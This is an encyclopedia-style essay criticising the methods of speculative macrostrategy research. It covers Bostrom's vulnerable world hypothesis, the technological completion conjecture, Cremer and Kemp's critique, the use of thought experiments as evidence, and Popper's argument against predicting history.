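# Criticism of the methods of speculative macrostrategy research

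## What macrostrategy is and how it argues

Macrostrategy is research on how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. Researchers ask which actions, such as slowing one technology or agreeing a treaty on another, would still matter in a thousand or a million years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered the field, and for most of its history it was based at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Much of the work used what critics call the armchair method, which means reasoning about cases and concepts without collecting new data. These critics, including some from inside the field, doubt that the method can support the advice researchers have drawn from it.

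The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page lists topics ranging from artificial general intelligence and population ethics to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe.

### The institute and its successors

Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the donor James Martin. Sandberg, one of its researchers, later wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warned that it would not be unbiased. According to Sandberg (2024), the institute started with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked there, but a philosopher ran it and it answered to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising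 from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg acknowledges that the institute rested on a bet that people can investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and use the results to guide decisions. Critics dispute this, and Sandberg says that finding out how far it was true became a long-running project of its own.

Critics have less to dispute in some of the institute's other work, which was empirical. Its researchers surveyed AI experts, used the fossil record to put an upper bound on the rate of natural extinction, and published a much-cited study in *Science* of how well government measures worked against Covid-19. The objections apply to the papers about the whole future of civilisation, where there was little or nothing to measure.

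Few people do such research in 2026. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on macrostrategy relevant to AI, and its *Macrostrategy research* guide says there is no agreed name for what they do. The guide's clearest example is Forethought, a group that Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar set up to study a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how such a transition might unfold, of which *AI 2027* is the best known. Bostrom founded a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and is its principal researcher. The field has narrowed towards AI since the Oxford years, but it still takes on very large questions. In September 2026, for example, Forethought posted a piece on superintelligent surveillance aboard space probes as a guard against "galactic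 anarchy".

### Existential risk and expected value

Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying the potential for a good future. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. A definition based on extinction therefore has to count only early extinction as a catastrophe.

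An existential catastrophe does not have to kill everyone. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorted existential risks by their relation to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might go extinct before reaching it, never reach it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and then fall into ruin. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who criticise the field from within, point out in *Democratising Risk* that a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction by nuclear war would. Many people would find that absurd. Whether it is a mistake depends on what one thinks a good future contains, so it is not yet an objection to anyone's method.

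A newcomer also needs the idea of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 100 lives, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives and otherwise saves nobody. Their expected values are 100 and 1,000 lives, so someone who always chooses the higher expected value picks the second programme, knowing that it will almost certainly save nobody. An insurer can rely on this rule because it sells thousands of similar policies and has records of how often houses burn down. Macrostrategists apply it to events that will happen at most once, and the probability is usually somebody's judgement.

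The rule is close to the centre of the field. In his talk *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom (2016) presented the subject as the difficulties facing anyone who wants to maximise the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions. The case for putting existential risk first also depends on the rule. Bostrom argues that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in that risk have enormous expected value.

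### Four ways of arguing

Critics have attacked four working methods in particular. They are easier to judge apart, although most of the famous papers use more than one.

An imagined case describes a situation that has never occurred, reduced to a few features, so that a researcher can ask what would follow from it or what people ought to do in it. For example, Bostrom imagines a world of "easy nukes", where weapons of mass destruction are simple to get and use, and asks what sort of policing could preserve civilisation. Researchers use imagined cases because they have no sample of extinct civilisations to study.

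A general conjecture is a broad claim about how technology or civilisation behaves, which a researcher offers as plausible, without proof, and then uses as a premise. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that if technological development does not cease, humanity will in the long run obtain all the important basic capabilities. The effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, treats assessing such claims as a main task of macrostrategy. The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry lists Bostrom's conjecture alongside the "hinge of history" hypothesis, which holds that the present is an unusually influential time.

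A multi-step argument combines premises to reach a conclusion that none of them would suggest alone. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper that Sandberg calls foundational, Bostrom reasons that a utilitarian should want to settle the universe quickly because its resources are going unused. He then adds that extinction would lose all of those resources while delay loses few, so for a utilitarian safety matters far more than speed. Researchers in the field call a point that reverses an argument's conclusion in this way a crucial consideration, and much of the institute's macrostrategy work consisted of looking for more of them.

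The remaining method multiplies a rough probability by very large stakes. Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist, and concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth more than a billion human lives.

The methods also depend on each other. Imagining an easily made doomsday weapon gives no reason to expect one. The completion conjecture would give a reason, since it holds that anything physics permits will eventually be built. Multiplying by the size of the future then makes even a doubtful danger look urgent. A reader who is unsure about the conjecture should therefore be less sure about the urgency too, which is easy to forget by the end of a paper.

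### The critics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released their critique in December 2021, while Cremer was working at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They call the study of global catastrophe vital but complain that a single approach has dominated it.

Cremer and Kemp trace what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, no matter who enjoys it or when. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is likely to have the best effects on the very long-run future. Together, these beliefs imply that a technologically mature future could hold immense value, that failing to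 reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. Cremer and Kemp argue that the approach is too far from what most people believe, flawed in its methods, and liable to recommend dangerous measures. They propose separating the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of the future, borrowing methods from disaster research and climate science, bringing more kinds of people into the field, and letting ordinary citizens judge its recommendations.

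The label "techno-utopian approach" is the critics' own, and it describes what they call an ideal type. Individual authors may hold only some of the beliefs, just as capitalist countries differ from one another. This is a legitimate way to describe a tendency, but it makes the criticism harder to apply to any one researcher, who can reply that the description fits somebody else. An objection to the approach therefore counts against a particular paper only if the paper fits the description. The critics' case is fairly strong here. They write about "existential risk studies", but the texts in which they find the approach most clearly stated are by Bostrom, including "Astronomical Waste".

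Other critics have narrower targets. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk leave out factors, such as the dangers that later centuries will bring, which would make the results much smaller. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objects to making decisions based on one chain of best guesses, which he calls sequence thinking. He prefers cluster thinking, which weighs several separate perspectives and limits how much any uncertain one can count. Karnofsky has also contributed to macrostrategy himself. 80,000 Hours lists his series "The Most Important Century" among the field's influential works, while Cremer and Kemp say it strongly echoes the techno-utopian approach.

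Another group of critics follows Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that a scientific claim must be refutable by observation. Forecasts about the distant future cannot be refuted this way within the lifetime of anyone who acts on them. These critics conclude that the probabilities attached to such forecasts have no real basis, and that multiplying them by anything is a mistake.

The institute's own researchers also published on the weak points of this kind of reasoning. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when an expert report gives a disaster a very low probability, the chance of an error in the report's theory, model or arithmetic may be larger than that probability. If a report puts the danger at one in a billion, and one in a thousand such reports contains a serious mistake, then most of the reader's remaining worry should be about the mistake.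 They applied this to the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet and, as Sandberg recounts, found earlier safety analyses somewhat flawed. They were examining physicists' reassurances, but the argument could also apply to reports that aren't reassuring.

### Objecting to the method and objecting to the ethics

Many people dislike macrostrategy because they dislike longtermism, the view that protecting the well-being of future people matters as much as protecting that of people alive today. That is a disagreement about ethics, and the criticism of method can be right or wrong regardless of who wins it. The summary of Bostrom's 2016 talk already separates the two, since it describes the difficulties as arising for anyone who maximises expected long-term value, and particularly for those whose altruism is neutral about time.

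Someone may believe that a child born in ten thousand years counts as much as a child born today, but reject macrostrategy's methods because they think nobody can work out which present actions will help that child. Someone else may reject that ethical view and care only about people now living, yet still use imagined cases and rough probabilities to decide how much a government should spend over the next twenty years on preventing engineered pandemics.

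Cremer and Kemp object to both the field's values and its methods, and the revised version of *Democratising Risk* (2024) separates these objections more clearly. Its opening summary lists the unrepresentative values under one heading and the limitations of method under another. Those limitations are an apparent belief that technology advances whatever people decide, risk models that treat threats one by one, and reliance on expected value under uncertainty. The evidence that the values are unrepresentative includes a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. This is decent evidence that the moral outlook is a minority one, but it doesn't show that anybody has reasoned badly. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that representativeness does not settle whether the beliefs are right.

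One criticism of the field's values is also a criticism of its method. If an existential risk is a threat to humanity's "potential", an analyst must decide what that potential is before listing the threats to it. Two analysts with the same facts and different values will then produce different lists, and a reader who sees only the lists cannot tell which parts rest on facts and which on values. That is a fault of method even if one of the analysts has the correct values. The problem is less serious when the risk is outright extinction, which is a disaster under nearly every moral outlook.

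The conclusions also do not depend on the more exotic ethics. Someone with no interest in space or posthumans might hope that eight billion ordinary people will go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and might give each future life one hundredth of the weight of a present one. At 80 years a life, that future contains about ten trillion people. Even after the discount, they count for as much as 100 billion people today, about twelve times the number now alive, so the future still dominates. The calculation leaves out how far any particular action would change the chance of getting that future. The ethics does not address that question, which is about what researchers can know and how they could come to know it.

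A good objection to the method therefore has to show that it yields unreliable conclusions or leads to bad decisions, not just that a conclusion sounds strange. Sandberg recalls that several of the institute's topics met with "sneers of derision" and became respectable some years later. But respectability is also weak evidence that an argument is right. The editors of 80,000 Hours cite Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, whose vivid picture of imminent famine helped move governments to act. Many Indian states later made sterilisation a condition of water, ration cards and medical care. The fears turned out to be wildly overblown. A good objection can draw on cases like this, in which an argument convinced people, turned out to be wrong and did harm.

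Such evidence is scarce for macrostrategy itself, because events so rarely settle its claims. 80,000 Hours warns would-be researchers that they often will not be able to check their conclusions against reality. Critics therefore need other kinds of evidence. The method would look less reliable if a small and equally defensible change to one premise reversed the conclusion, if the same form of argument supported two incompatible policies, or if forecasters who reason this way did badly on questions whose answers become known. A critic who argues that the method leads to bad decisions must also identify another way of deciding that was available to the same people at the time and would probably have served them better.

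## Thought experiments as evidence for policy

Macrostrategists use thought experiments, as physicists do. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box being pulled through empty space, and reasoned that no measurement inside the box could distinguish the pull from gravity. Bostrom reasons in the same way about a whole civilisation in the "easy nukes" case from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Critics can grant that such cases are good for generating ideas, but they object that imagined cases are a poor guide to what is likely, which a government needs to know.

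### Where the knowledge comes from

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton asks how anyone can learn about nature from a thought experiment, since the thinker has to imagine the result instead of observing it. He answers in *On Thought Experiments* (2004) that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in the form of a story, which makes the argument vivid but adds no evidence. Any knowledge it produces was already in the premises, some of them unstated, and the thinker draws it out by deduction or induction.

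One of Norton's examples of a thought experiment going wrong comes from special relativity, in which a moving object is shorter along its direction of travel. A rod is cut out of a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves, and sent back towards the slot at high speed and at an angle. To an observer on the plate, the rod has shrunk and passes through easily, but to an observer on the rod, the slot has shrunk and the rod cannot pass. This contradiction comes from the unstated and false assumption that the rod and the slot look parallel to both observers, and someone who missed it could wrongly conclude that moving objects do not shrink at all. After correcting for the tilt, both observers agree that the rod gets through.

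On this account, a thought experiment can be checked by writing out its premises, including the unstated ones, and asking what supports each. Changing the details also helps to show which ones matter to the argument. Newton's argument about a spinning bucket of water is the same whether the bucket is wood or leather, but other changes would ruin it.

The philosopher James Brown holds that a few special thought experiments give direct insight into the laws of nature. Norton replies that the only way to tell a true insight from a false one is to check the argument. Their dispute does not affect macrostrategy, since nobody claims direct insight into the future of civilisation.

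### Possible cases and likely ones

Suppose a man glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief about the time is true and he has a good reason for it, yet most people would say that he doesn't know what time it is. Even if this has never happened, the case refutes the claim that knowledge is simply true belief backed by a good reason, and it separates two concepts that usually go together. But it doesn't help anyone find out how many of the town's clocks have stopped, which requires counting them or learning something about how they break.

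An imagined case can also reveal what people's principles commit them to. Opponents of torture often face the ticking-bomb case, in which a prisoner knows where a bomb is and torture will make him reveal it in time. Someone who would allow torture there does not believe that it is wrong in every conceivable case. But a law against torture has to work for interrogators who are unsure whether there is a bomb or whether they have the right prisoner. Spino (2012), in *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases*, argues that the case has no force as a counterexample to anti-torture policies, but still gives it a role in ethical discussion.

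Philosophers have argued for decades about how far to trust unrealistic cases in ethics. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), Jonathan Dancy calls it hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. Jackson explains in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) that, for Dancy, a feature may matter differently in an imagined case than in an actual one. Dancy also asks whether such a case shows that an act is right overall or only that something counts in its favour, a question policymakers have reason to ask too.

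In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes attacked thought experiments about personal identity, such as those in which people split in two. She objected that they leave out the background conditions. A laboratory experimenter knows these conditions and keeps them fixed, but nobody knows what else would be different in a world where people divided. *The trouble with thought experiments* (Goodenough 2011) likewise holds that far-fetched cases face particular problems, especially if they assume something impossible. It is hard to say which cases count as far-fetched, a question that Elster took up in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011).

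Adrian Walsh, in *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011), thinks the soundness of the surrounding argument mostly matters rather than the realism of the case. The argument must also respect the fact that practical problems depend on how things happen to be. If someone says that eating meat is wrong because it involves killing animals, imagining a future in which meat grows in vats does not answer them, since the claim was about the meat people eat now. Keith Dowding, in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022), borrows from social science the distinction between internal validity (whether an experiment establishes its result in its own setting) and external validity (whether the result carries over to other settings). He accepts that imaginary cases can fail in either way, but does not think this discredits the method.

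Walsh's test suits macrostrategy better than a ban on unrealistic cases would, because planners have to think about technologies that do not exist yet, and all of these are unrealistic in some sense. But macrostrategy relies on its cases for more than ethics usually does. In the ticking-bomb case, the author stipulates what will happen and asks the reader only for a moral judgement. In "easy nukes", Bostrom has to predict what would happen, so he needs to be right about how millions of people would behave.

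### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

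To show what such a technology might look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining the danger, which spreads the secret. He and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. But physicists shut out of their field guess the reason, employees leak it, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves. In the optimistic scenario, after the first cities are destroyed, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on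 the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has broken down too far for anyone to build more.

The story goes so badly partly because of how the world is governed, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are involved. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

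The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

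Variations on the story help to identify the source of the danger. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one small bomb, and Bostrom thinks most cities might escape. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. In "safe first strike", only large states can build nuclear weapons, but submarines are easy to track, so whichever superpower attacks first comes through relatively unharmed. The danger there comes from the incentives of two governments, so closer policing of individuals would not remove it. This is a good use of imagined cases, because someone who had not distinguished these dangers might well have proposed the same remedy for all of them.

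### From a possible technology to a reason to prepare

Several further premises, which Bostrom does not list, must all hold for these cases to give policymakers a reason to prepare now.

| Premise | Support from "easy nukes" |
|---|---|
| A technology that makes mass destruction easy for small groups is conceivable. | Full. The story describes one without contradiction. |
| Nature permits at least one such technology. | None. Physics rules out the one in the story. |
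| Someone will find it if research continues. | None. This needs something like the technological completion conjecture. |
| Once found, it would devastate civilisation as the world is now governed. | Partial. The story offers a mechanism, but the author supplies the human behaviour. |
| Clear warning would come too late to start preparing then. | Little. The main evidence is the slowness of real treaties. |
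| Some preparation would work against a technology that nobody can yet describe. | None. |
| The preparation would do more good than harm. | None. |

Bostrom's story of a nuclear explosion made with glass, metal and a battery is so concrete that readers can easily miss the gap between what is conceivable and what is physically possible. He says plainly that nobody can make one this way. For technologies that might really pose such a danger, he turns to fields such as synthetic biology, where the evidence has to come from people who know what equipment and skill it takes to make a dangerous pathogen.

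Some critics overstate this point. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligent AI, but the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that Bostrom never explains how it would emerge and calls it a "mere assumption". Every thought experiment starts from an assumption, and this is a fault only if the author forgets it when drawing conclusions.

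The urn metaphor does not provide the missing probability either. If each important invention has a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one in the next thousand inventions is about 63%. If each has a one in a million chance, it is about 0.1%. The metaphor is compatible with both figures. A record with no black balls favors the lower one, but how strongly depends on how many past inventions count as draws and whether future ones will resemble them.

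Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor has limits. In the plain urn, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so trying to avoid the dangerous ones would make no sense. He suggests adding textures that hint at the colour, or elastic bands that pull some balls out after others. These details affect the conclusion, unlike the material of Newton's bucket. Someone who pictures the plain urn will want protection against every possible danger, whereas textured balls give a reason to look for warning signs and hold back particular lines of research.

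Bostrom's claim that an easy bomb would devastate civilisation requires hundreds of people who would each destroy at least one city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000, which is more than enough. If the fraction were one in a billion, there would be only eight such people, and destroying eight cities would fall far short of his definition of devastation. His evidence includes attempts by Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo to get nuclear and biological weapons. He also argues that human character is so diverse that for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. This makes the larger figure believable, but researchers would have to study actual people to check it.

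### How people would respond

Critics often object that stylised cases leave out the social responses that decide real outcomes. This is only partly true of "easy nukes", where Bostrom's characters try secrecy, lobbying, bans, confiscation and surveillance, and city dwellers flee. The problem is closer to the one Wilkes raised. Bostrom decides how well each response works, and readers know too little about the imagined society to check him. In a convincing version of the story, people who have seen a city burn could report suspicious neighbours much more readily than people do now, or they could stop trusting the authorities altogether.

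The history of the bomb provides a partial check. The EA Forum's *vulnerable world hypothesis* entry includes Bertrand Russell's 1945 warning that, unless the world abolished war, there was "a real probability" of St Paul's and the British Museum becoming heaps of rubble. The world did not abolish war, and both buildings still stand. By Bostrom's own account, no one has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki and only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Russell understood the weapon's power but gave too little weight to measures short of ending war.

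Bostrom can answer that the world may have been lucky. He cites one estimate that puts the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war below 50%, and also mentions scholars who think the danger was low throughout. Since experts disagree this much about a real danger, even with archives and retired officials to consult, nobody should be very confident about how the society in a thought experiment would cope with an invented weapon.

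This objection weakens the policy argument more than the hypothesis. If people responded to the first lost city by cooperating and policing on an unprecedented scale, they would have left the semi-anarchic default condition, which the hypothesis allows for with the word "unless". The policy argument depends on whether they could do this in time without having prepared. Bostrom relies here on history, in which decades of effort produced only limited nuclear disarmament and action on climate change has been slow, although governments did deal with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. He adds that a blogger might work out how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a means of mass destruction, leaving only hours or days to respond. These are good reasons to expect too little warning, and they don't depend on his thought experiment about glass and batteries.

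### Conditional claims and invented scenarios

Defenders can fairly say that Bostrom claims less than his critics suppose. He writes that his considerations need further analysis before they could settle any policy, and that the reason they give for stronger policing and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But this concedes much of the critics' point, because he gives no figure for that probability. Without some estimate of it, a government can't decide how much money or liberty to give up.

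A bare possibility can still justify an investigation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Imagining the disaster gave the physicists a reason to calculate, and the calculations helped them judge how seriously to take it. Calculations can also be wrong, which is a reason to check more carefully. Bostrom recalls that scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. But Teller's worry was only a reason to check, and not by itself a reason to halt the project at a time when Germany might have been building a bomb.

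Ordinary risk planning also uses invented scenarios. Cold War strategists planned for a surprise nuclear attack, although no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Both superpowers put missiles on submarines so that they could strike back, and Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely credit this ability with making the standoff more stable. For a time the United States also kept some of its nuclear bombers in the air continuously, which was very expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Planners could choose between these precautions against the same imagined attack because they had facts about real submarines, bombers and crews. Nobody has equivalent facts about an unknown black ball.

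Cremer and Kemp reject the defence that the hypothesis is only a thought experiment. They point out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with policy implications, and then presented it to the wider public in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, on Sam Harris's podcast and in an essay in *Aeon*. These choices affect who will read the argument and what they will expect from it, but not whether the hypothesis is true.

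The policy summary at the start of Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" combines claims that need very different amounts of support. A single coherent counterexample is enough to show that technology policy should not unquestioningly assume that all technological progress is beneficial. Bostrom also suggests that a few closely monitored companies should synthesise DNA as a service, so that not everybody can buy a machine. That proposal depends on facts about biology and could be sensible even if no possible technology would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. The summary also describes worldwide real-time surveillance as necessary for any general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within everyone's reach. This claim is conditional, since Bostrom does not claim there that such inventions are coming, but an official skimming the page could easily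 take it for advice.

Bostrom says that he will discuss the drawbacks of such measures only briefly, because they are already well known, and that he is not judging the overall balance. A philosopher can reasonably examine one consideration at a time, but the officials who read *Global Policy* have to weigh all of them before they act, and to do so they would need at least a rough idea of how likely a black ball is.

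## Conjectures that are hard to test, and how past claims have fared

The urn analogy does not show how likely a black ball is. Much depends on the technological completion conjecture, and critics complain that nobody can test claims of this sort. If no observation could count against a claim, it may survive for decades even if it has no merit. But people call claims untestable for at least four reasons, and researchers can address most of them.

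### What people mean by "untestable"

Some claims have no deadline. The prediction that humanity will one day settle other star systems may turn out to be right, but it can't be proved wrong just because it hasn't happened yet.

Other claims depend on an event that may never happen. The claim that an all-out war between nuclear powers would starve most of the survivors is definite, but nobody can check it directly unless such a war happens. Scientists can check parts of it, such as how much smoke burning cities give off and how a few cold summers affect harvests.

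Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test because nobody would be left to record that they came true. Survival wouldn't refute them either, unless the forecaster was nearly certain of extinction. For example, Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years implies that humanity will probably avoid one.

A claim can also be too vague to check. Cremer and Kemp make this complaint about the definitions of existential risk, asking how severe the damage to humanity's potential has to be and how likely it has to be that the damage is permanent. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a given disaster qualified.

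An author can fix a vague conjecture by defining its terms, and one with no deadline by adding a date or a list of events expected along the way. Conjectures about extinction are harder to test, because researchers have to look for warning signs and near misses, then argue that the warning signs lead to extinction, which is often the point in dispute.

### The technological completion conjecture

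Bostrom (2009) conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that technology could provide, unless research efforts "effectively cease". This is hard to test because it has no deadline, its condition might not be met, and the words "important", "basic" and "effectively" are all loose. Of the problems listed, it avoids only the one where nobody would survive to check the outcome.

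Bostrom says the conjecture isn't true by definition, and he describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. It is hard to see how anyone could find out that either had happened. Suppose that by 2500 nobody has built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom. A believer in the conjecture can say that the machine will come later, that it was never physically possible, or that it was not an important basic capability. Any of these could be true, but because all three are available, the believer never has to give up the conjecture.

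Bostrom supports the conjecture by comparing the possible capabilities to a large box and research effort to sand that someone pours into it. The way they pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. He means that better instruments and better understanding eventually make a neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough. This has happened with reading the genome of a bacterium, which took a team about a year in the mid-1990s and now takes a small laboratory a day or so. But the analogy assumes that progress elsewhere will eventually make every possible technology easy. Some technologies may always need an enormous effort that is useful for nothing else, and a lasting ban could prevent that effort.

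He allows that someone might find the general idea plausible without believing the conjecture is strictly true. A weaker version, that humanity will obtain most of the important capabilities, is easier to believe but less useful to anyone worried about black balls, since a black ball could be one of the exceptions.

Macrostrategists find the conjecture attractive because it saves them from predicting the course of research. If people will eventually obtain everything possible, a forecaster only has to work out what is possible, which is a question about physics. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulations and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Researchers have done a good deal of this work on Drexler's own subject, manufacturing with atomic precision, but Bostrom notes that experts still disagree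 about whether it is feasible.

### Does the conjecture make technology inevitable?

Cremer and Kemp connect the conjecture with technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path whatever people decide. They say that much existential-risk research treats dangerous inventions as if they came from outside society, and so rarely examines why people make them. Some researchers hold the subtler view that military and economic competition more or less guarantees that somebody will build any technology that brings a strategic advantage.

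Cremer and Kemp argue that both views lead researchers to dismiss bans and moratoriums. Researchers instead recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up some technologies and slowing down others so that the protective ones come first. Cremer and Kemp do not see why changing the order of inventions across the whole world should be easier than banning a few of them.

Cremer and Kemp's main counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and they say it seems to have curtailed further research. They also doubt that competition always leads people to adopt the better machine. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners preferred steam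 partly because they could install engines in towns, where plenty of people were desperate for work.

Bostrom can reply that his conjecture leaves open when capabilities arrive, in what order, and whether anybody uses them. He says that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution at all. A treaty that keeps weather weapons out of use for fifty years is compatible with the conjecture. The treaty also permits peaceful weather modification, and several countries still seed clouds to make rain, so the capability still exists. And if cloud seeding was never very effective as a weapon, governments gave up little by agreeing not to use it as one.

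The treaty therefore does little to weaken the conjecture. It is better evidence against the conclusion some people draw from the conjecture, that trying to stop a technology is pointless. A government can't infer from a claim about the indefinitely long run whether a ban would hold for thirty years, and thirty years without an easy recipe for a pandemic would be worth having. Cremer and Kemp also note that existential-risk researchers are often willing to stop dangerous biological experiments but not AI research. This would be odd if their real reason for not stopping AI research were that nobody can stop a technology.

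### Popper's argument against predicting history

Popper thought some forecasts impossible, however carefully the forecaster words them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he starts from the premises that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, and that no theory of history can predict the future of society as physics predicts the motion of the planets. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Popper found convincing in itself because people can't anticipate today what they will only know tomorrow.

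Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, applies this argument to the Future of Humanity Institute, accusing its scholars of "historicism", Popper's word for the belief that social science should predict history by discovering its laws or trends. Max Daniel, a researcher at the institute, had replied to an earlier essay in the series that climate scientists also make long-range predictions, and that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate but is not a different kind of problem. Masrani answers that it is a different kind, because climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. Masrani's example of such a trend is the growth of a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, but will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

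Masrani is right that trends differ from laws, but the difference does not separate climate from AI as neatly as he suggests. Physicists can estimate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. How much carbon dioxide people emit depends on politics and future inventions, so climate scientists describe several paths that emissions might take and work out what would follow from each. Popper explicitly allowed such conditional predictions. Macrostrategists can make them too, and often do, but they have nothing like the well-tested physics that connects emissions to warming.

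Popper's premise also covers less than it seems to, because people can sometimes know that a discovery is coming without knowing what it will be. A company that starts a drug trial can predict that it will know in three years whether the drug works. In 1990 geneticists planned to finish sequencing the human genome within fifteen years, and they took thirteen. In both cases people already had a method and knew roughly how long it would take, unlike anyone who forecast superintelligence in the 1990s.

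In the 2009 paper, Bostrom argues that predictability is a matter of degree, so that ruling out a single scenario, or giving good reasons for thinking one more probable than another, already counts as predicting something. He adds that the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. For example, we may know that a traveller will have reached her destination after five hours without knowing where she will be after one. This reasoning works for travellers with a destination and for the fate of the stars, but it works for civilisation only if something like the completion conjecture is true. Otherwise there is no reason to think that civilisation is heading anywhere in particular.

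Probabilistic and conditional claims therefore survive Popper's argument that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge. The argument is still a good reason to distrust anyone who offers narrow ranges for events that depend on new ideas, and it applies equally to confident denials. Masrani calls the prediction of artificial general intelligence within fifty years "completely nonsensical", but if Popper is right, nobody can rule out its arrival in that time.

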